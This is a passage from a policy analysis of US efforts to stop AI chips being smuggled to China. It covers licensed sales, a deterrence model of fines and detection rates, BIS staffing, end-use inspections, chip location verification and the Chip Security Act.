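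The approvals still matter because exporters may be able to use them later. The number of chips approved is also close to the 900,000 H200s that CNAS thought the January 2026 rule's cap on sales to China would permit, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

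### Is enforcement worth its cost?

A sceptic could conclude from these figures that chasing smugglers achieves little. The government was willing to license more computing power than smugglers had supplied, Chinese factories already make a large amount, and companies could rent still more abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that smuggling seems unlikely to provide the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with American cloud companies.

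The argument about licensed sales would be stronger if the chips had been delivered. It also leaves out the purpose of a licence, which is to put conditions on a sale. The January 2026 policy requires independent testing, among other conditions, and the plan for H200 sales included a 25% fee to the US government. A buyer has little reason to accept these terms if it can easily get the same chip from a smuggler. Smugglers also supply B200s, which are more than twice as powerful as the H200 and exceed the policy's performance limit.

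Licensed supply may reduce smuggling, though. Epoch found signs that demand for smuggled chips fell when the United States first allowed H20 sales to resume. If that pattern holds, a government that licenses more of the less powerful chips could focus its investigators on the most powerful ones.

The claim that Chinese chips are good enough is weaker for companies trying to build the most advanced models. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. That count is now old,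 but in two cases on Epoch's list, brokers charged 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer's price, which customers would be unlikely to pay if a Huawei chip met their needs.

Enforcement does less to restrict smaller users. A weapons laboratory that needs 2,000 chips can probably buy them from Huawei, however strictly the licences are enforced in Malaysia. Enforcement can do more to limit the number of companies that can train very large models. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents is comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Those chips would be much less useful for training such models if they were scattered among hundreds of buyers than if they were in one company's data centres, and nobody has published good evidence of how concentrated they are.

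The direct cost of enforcement is small. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement across all controlled products in 2024, roughly the price of 1,600 AI chips. The larger burden falls on lawful businesses, such as the Thai data centres waiting for servers after the November rule. The sceptic's argument is therefore more persuasive against broad licence requirements than against hiring more investigators.

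### What data would settle the question

The most useful records for smuggling are serial numbers matched to locations. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used them to trace a rack of 72 restricted chips in a Shanghai data centre back to a Malaysian customer (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold to a new owner.

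To replace Epoch's guess about undetected smuggling with a measurement, BIS could choose 1,000 chips at random from Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia and ask the owners to prove where they are. If 50 were missing, then about 5% of all the chips in those sales would be missing, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The margin would be wider in practice because chips disappear whole servers or pallets at a time. Some missing chips might also have innocent explanations.

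Measuring rentals would require cloud providers to report how much computing power they supply to customers with Chinese parent companies. Licence applications under the November rule should give BIS some of this information by February 2027, but only for large tenants whose providers comply. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have helped collect it from American providers.

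Licensed sales should be the easiest to measure, because sellers know what they have shipped. The committee's chair used his powers under ECRA to publish the approvals. Publishing the number of chips delivered under each licence would show how many of the 879,000 approved chips had reached China and how many could still be shipped.

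## Whether breaches are detected and punished often enough to deter

A fine deters a smuggler only if it costs more, on average, than smuggling earns. Suppose a dealer sells chips for V dollars and keeps a share m of that price as profit. The dealer also faces a probability p of a fine equal to k times the value of the sale:

Expected gain = mV − p × kV

Smuggling is profitable for a dealer when p, the share of smuggled sales that are fined, is below m/k, where m is the profit margin and k is the fine as a multiple of the sale's value. For most AI servers, the maximum fine is twice the value of the sale. With that fine and a profit margin of 50%, the government would have to fine the dealer for more than 25% of smuggled sales to make smuggling unprofitable.

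Documented black-market prices are rare, but Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes two in which brokers charged 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer. A broker who buys a server for $100,000 and sells it for $206,000 keeps $106,000, or 51% of the sale price. The table shows the share of sales the government would have to punish to eliminate the profit at these two mark-ups and, for comparison, at a hypothetical 200%.

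| Mark-up | Profit as a share of the sale price | Fine equal to the value | Fine of twice the value | Fine of twice the value, plus loss of the goods or proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| 106% | 51% | 51% | 26% | 17% |
| 200% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 22% |

The last column covers cases in which the government also seizes the goods before the sale or takes all the proceeds afterwards. Either one costs the dealer another V, so the break-even point falls to m/(k + 1).

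A single dealer probably earns less than these margins, because the mark-up also covers freight, false paperwork and other middlemen. But margins can rise. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese buyers as "willing to pay almost any price". If tougher enforcement makes chips scarcer, the price rises and so does the reward for dealers who stay in business. Enforcement may still work, since Chinese companies can afford fewer chips at the higher price.

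### Prison, lost trade and empty companies

Prison changes the calculation most for small smugglers. Suppose a dealer makes $5 million on a $10 million sale and would pay $10 million to avoid prison. The threat of prison then lowers the break-even probability from 25% to about 17%. If the dealer instead makes $50 million on a $100 million sale and would still pay $10 million to avoid prison, the probability falls only to about 24%. Courts can impose longer sentences for larger schemes, but they can't lengthen them in proportion to the money.

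Prison sentences are well below the 20-year maximum. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of about three and a half years per conviction. That average includes companies, which cannot go to prison, and people convicted of drug or firearms offences.

An established company has more to fear from losing its export privileges. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. A denial order could have threatened Super Micro's other foreign sales, a much larger loss than the profit on one customer.

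Fines are a stronger deterrent for companies with thin margins. If each fine is twice the sale price, a server maker that keeps 10% of the price as profit would lose money on illegal sales, on average, if BIS fined more than 5% of them. For a chip designer that keeps 70%, the figure is 35%.

If a shell company's owners have already taken out the profit and left assets worth a tenth of the sale, BIS can collect no more than that tenth, however large the fine. With a 50% margin, the owners would still profit even if BIS caught them every time. Only prison or the seizure of their own property would change that, and a dealer who stays in China faces little risk of either.

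### How much smuggling has led to charges

Nobody has measured how often breaches involving AI chips are detected and punished. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of smuggling, but many of the schemes found have not led to charges.

By a rough estimate, the Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases account for about 18% of the 660,000 chips that Epoch's central estimate says were smuggled, or between 7% and 40% across its range. Epoch's figure for the Super Micro case, discounted for doubtful evidence, is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s. The Lui case and the chips that Hsu got to China add roughly 10,000 more at Lui's prices.

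Charges covering 18% of the chips would be enough to deter a dealer with a 28% mark-up if every charge led to the maximum fine. They would not deter one with a 106% mark-up unless the government also took the goods or proceeds. But almost all of the 18% comes from one case, Super Micro. Without it, the charges cover only about 2% of the remaining chips, so a smuggler who runs an ordinary-sized scheme has little reason to think the 18% applies.

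Charges don't always end in punishment. Ward's *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions and notes that a court excluded key evidence in one of them. If investigators find 40% of illegal sales, prosecutors bring charges over half of those and courts punish 80% of the people charged, the probability that an illegal sale is punished, p, is 16%.

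Sun's guilty plea could help prosecutors build cases against more people, because his plea agreement requires him to provide information and, if asked, to testify. Liaw is next due in court in May 2027.

Repeat smugglers face a higher risk. If each shipment has a 5% chance of exposure, a dealer who makes 20 shipments has a 64% chance that investigators will notice at least one, assuming the chances are independent:

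1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Investigators can then use the dealer's emails and bank records to trace earlier shipments. A dealer who opens a company for one sale and then closes it faces only the 5%, which is one reason shell companies are useful.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS has had few people to find these schemes. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024 for all its work, including licensing. It had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed and had last planned its workforce across the whole bureau in 2016.

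Congress has since given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more money. BIS had a budget of $235 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, but it had asked for $303 million (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025)).

BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions in total for 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents and 57 more people to generate leads and prosecute cases. The agents would cover all controlled products, from aircraft parts to firearms, so only some would look for AI chips.

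Officers stationed abroad matter most for detecting diversion because they can visit the buyer. BIS had 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* reports 25 by the time of the 2027 budget request, which would raise the number to more than 65.

Investigators still depend on luck and outside help. According to Citizen Portal, a speaker at a congressional hearing said BIS had learned of at least one case from a technology blog. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that its resources were "spread thin". In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1.

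Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that more agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). The 2025 figures support this. Export enforcement received $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, although probably half of that came from Cadence's settlement. But revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred everyone would collect no fines, and fines are easiest to collect from established companies with American assets.

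### What an end-use check can miss

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 were visits to buyers who should already have had the goods. BIS's officers abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 officers for most of the year, each did about 135 checks, or two to three a week, which leaves little time to examine a warehouse full of servers.

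Checks before shipment are much better at preventing diversion. The new licence requirements for Southeast Asia give BIS more chances to carry out these checks, if it has enough officers.

A visit after delivery may be too late, and the Super Micro case shows how one can fail. As the Thai company's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space (Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026)).

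In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were dummies. At the price in the Lui case, that many real servers would be worth about $590 million. When Commerce Department officials visited in December, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

Switching on a few of the servers would have exposed the replicas. If a tenth of a large stock is fake and the inspector picks servers at random, testing 22 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one fake:

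1 − 0.9^22 = 0.90

The inspector has to choose which servers to check, because a dishonest owner could present only the few real ones. Short notice would also help. According to EconoTimes, the labels were swapped on the eve of the Commerce inspection, so the buyer must have known it was coming.

Even a perfect inspection proves only that the servers were there that day. An owner could ship them to China the following week, and BIS might not return for years. Automatic location checks could detect such a move between inspections.

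### How response times limit a chip's distance

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops the owner from using a recorded reply. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest possible distance:

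Maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of response time adds at most 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

If a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border, and gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Even a reply from the main island of Hainan, China's southern island province, would take at least 13 milliseconds, because it is about 2,000 kilometres away.

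A slow reply is much less informative about a chip's location, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight and networks get congested. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a badly connected data centre in Johor. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip look farther from the server, but can't make it look closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down where the chip is.

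Confirming which country a chip is in is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within about a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. Signing the random number adds to the reply time, which makes the chip appear farther away.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip to hide its location. BIS would still know to visit the sites where chips had stopped responding, although this wouldn't prove diversion, because data centres also switch off chips for repairs. For Megaspeed, an automatic check could have shown which of the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue had stopped responding, and when.

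A more ambitious smuggler might extract a chip's secret key and use a computer in Malaysia to respond in the chip's place. Nvidia designs its hardware to prevent this, but the method is reliable only if the key stays protected.

### Trials and Nvidia's own tool

Companies already make commercial use of chips' ability to prove their identity, and researchers have demonstrated it on H100s (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). This is good evidence that the basic method works, but weaker evidence that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it. No public trial appears to have tested that.

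Nvidia has built its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional program that customers install to monitor their chips. It estimates where the chips are from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips and was considering older models. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases, such as the A100 and H100, are older models.

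Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use a tool meant to let BIS audit where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all of those chips were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the AI computing power sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025.

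The requirement also applies only to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI. A distributor or a company that buys servers for itself might not have to install anything. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). It could stop supplying them, but that would not deter a shell company that had already received its order.

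### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The department would choose the method, and regular inspections at the buyer's site could be enough.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point. A Commerce Department rule that allowed scheduled stock counts would repeat the weakness that people exploited with dummy servers in that case.

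Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. If the bill becomes law in December, sellers may not have to comply until the end of 2027. The bill would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

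The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers makes it hard to maintain that the mechanisms are infeasible, at least for newer, network-connected chips in data centres.

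China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a back door into customers' systems, which Nvidia denies. A signed reply to a random number reveals nothing about the customer's data, and the bill would not let anyone switch a chip off remotely. The concern is more reasonable for a monitoring program that also collects information about how the chips are performing. Customers could reduce that risk by having independent experts inspect the program's code and by limiting what it sends.

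This concern is more justified for Foster's next proposal, a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before connecting. A foreign hospital or bank might well hesitate to depend on hardware that needs American permission to run.

Opponents also fear that customers will switch to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with the strict export rules that he and his colleagues imposed on communications satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

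The comparison with satellites is a fair warning about the long term. For now, buyers outside China have fewer alternatives than satellite customers did, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. A light location check also seems less likely to drive them away than the licence requirements they already face.

### Why location checks don't reveal the tenant

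A location check would have found nothing wrong with the 2,304 chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta, because they were where the seller said they would be. Senator Tim Scott complained at the December hearing about Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix), but location verification does not detect that kind of use.

An auditor needs the provider's records to find a restricted tenant. Contracts and ownership documents identify the customer, payment records show who is really paying, and the software that assigns jobs to chips records how many chips each customer uses. The auditor can compare these records with the number of chips on the site.

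Suppose a data centre has 2,000 working H100s, and its records show that 1,200 of them serve customers whose owners the auditor has verified. The other 800 have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule if a restricted company uses them all. The provider should have to explain who uses them. They might be idle, which power records could help to confirm.

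Fleet Intelligence could provide a reliable count of the chips and perhaps show how busy they are, but it can't show whether the company behind a Singapore account belongs to someone in Shenzhen. An auditor would also have to check a sample of the job records against the machines, because a provider that hides a tenant can also falsify those records.

BIS could start with the data centres that have the most chips and the least information about their customers. If a provider has promised its tenants confidentiality, BIS could accept an independent auditor's report instead.

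### Would higher fines deter more smuggling?

Peters argues that the current fines under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He notes that ECRA's fixed maximum is about $374,000 per violation, while the law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million (The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026)). He says the administration would welcome working with Congress on stronger penalties.

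Raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would have little effect on large sales of AI chips, because twice the value of any sale above $600,000 already exceeds that. The maximum fine for one server at the Lui price would rise from $562,000 to $1.2 million, but the maximum for his order of 27 servers would stay at about $15.2 million. The change would matter more for cheap parts, software updates and repairs, where the fixed amount usually sets the maximum.

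Congress could instead raise the multiple. If the fine were four times the value, a dealer with a 50% margin would break even at a detection rate of 12.5% rather than 25%. In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, and it costs the government almost nothing.

Raising the maximum fine would deter sellers only if BIS imposed larger fines and could collect them. Bosch paid only a quarter of the legal maximum, and a higher maximum would not by itself raise fines like that one, because BIS bases them on the value of the sale. Nor would a larger fine deter a shell company that has no money to pay it.

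More investigators and better tracking look more useful for deterring smugglers than higher maximum fines. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help by raising the chance that someone reports a scheme. Larger fines make more sense for established sellers, especially those with high profit margins. They would also give companies more reason to disclose breaches voluntarily, provided BIS kept its discount for those that do.

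### Evidence that penalties change behaviour

No published study appears to have measured whether fines or prison sentences for export violations change what companies do. Studies of other crimes generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. These findings favour spending on detection, but a server maker with lawyers and a compliance department may respond differently from an individual offender.

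BIS's figures don't show whether enforcement is frequent enough to deter breaches. BIS reported 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before, which could mean that agents caught a larger share of offenders or that there were more offenders. Penalties, licence rules and the price of smuggled chips changed at the same time, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

In one case, Super Micro faced charges in 2006 over exports to Iran, and the sentencing memo called its fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes" (Fortune (2026)). Two decades later, prosecutors charged the company's co-founder over a scheme that Fortune compares with the earlier one.

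Super Micro set up an export control programme while the government was investigating the Iran case, which led to its first penalty, and its compliance staff put the Thai buyer's orders on hold. If prosecutors are right about Liaw, the earlier case may have changed the company's procedures without deterring an executive who could get around them.
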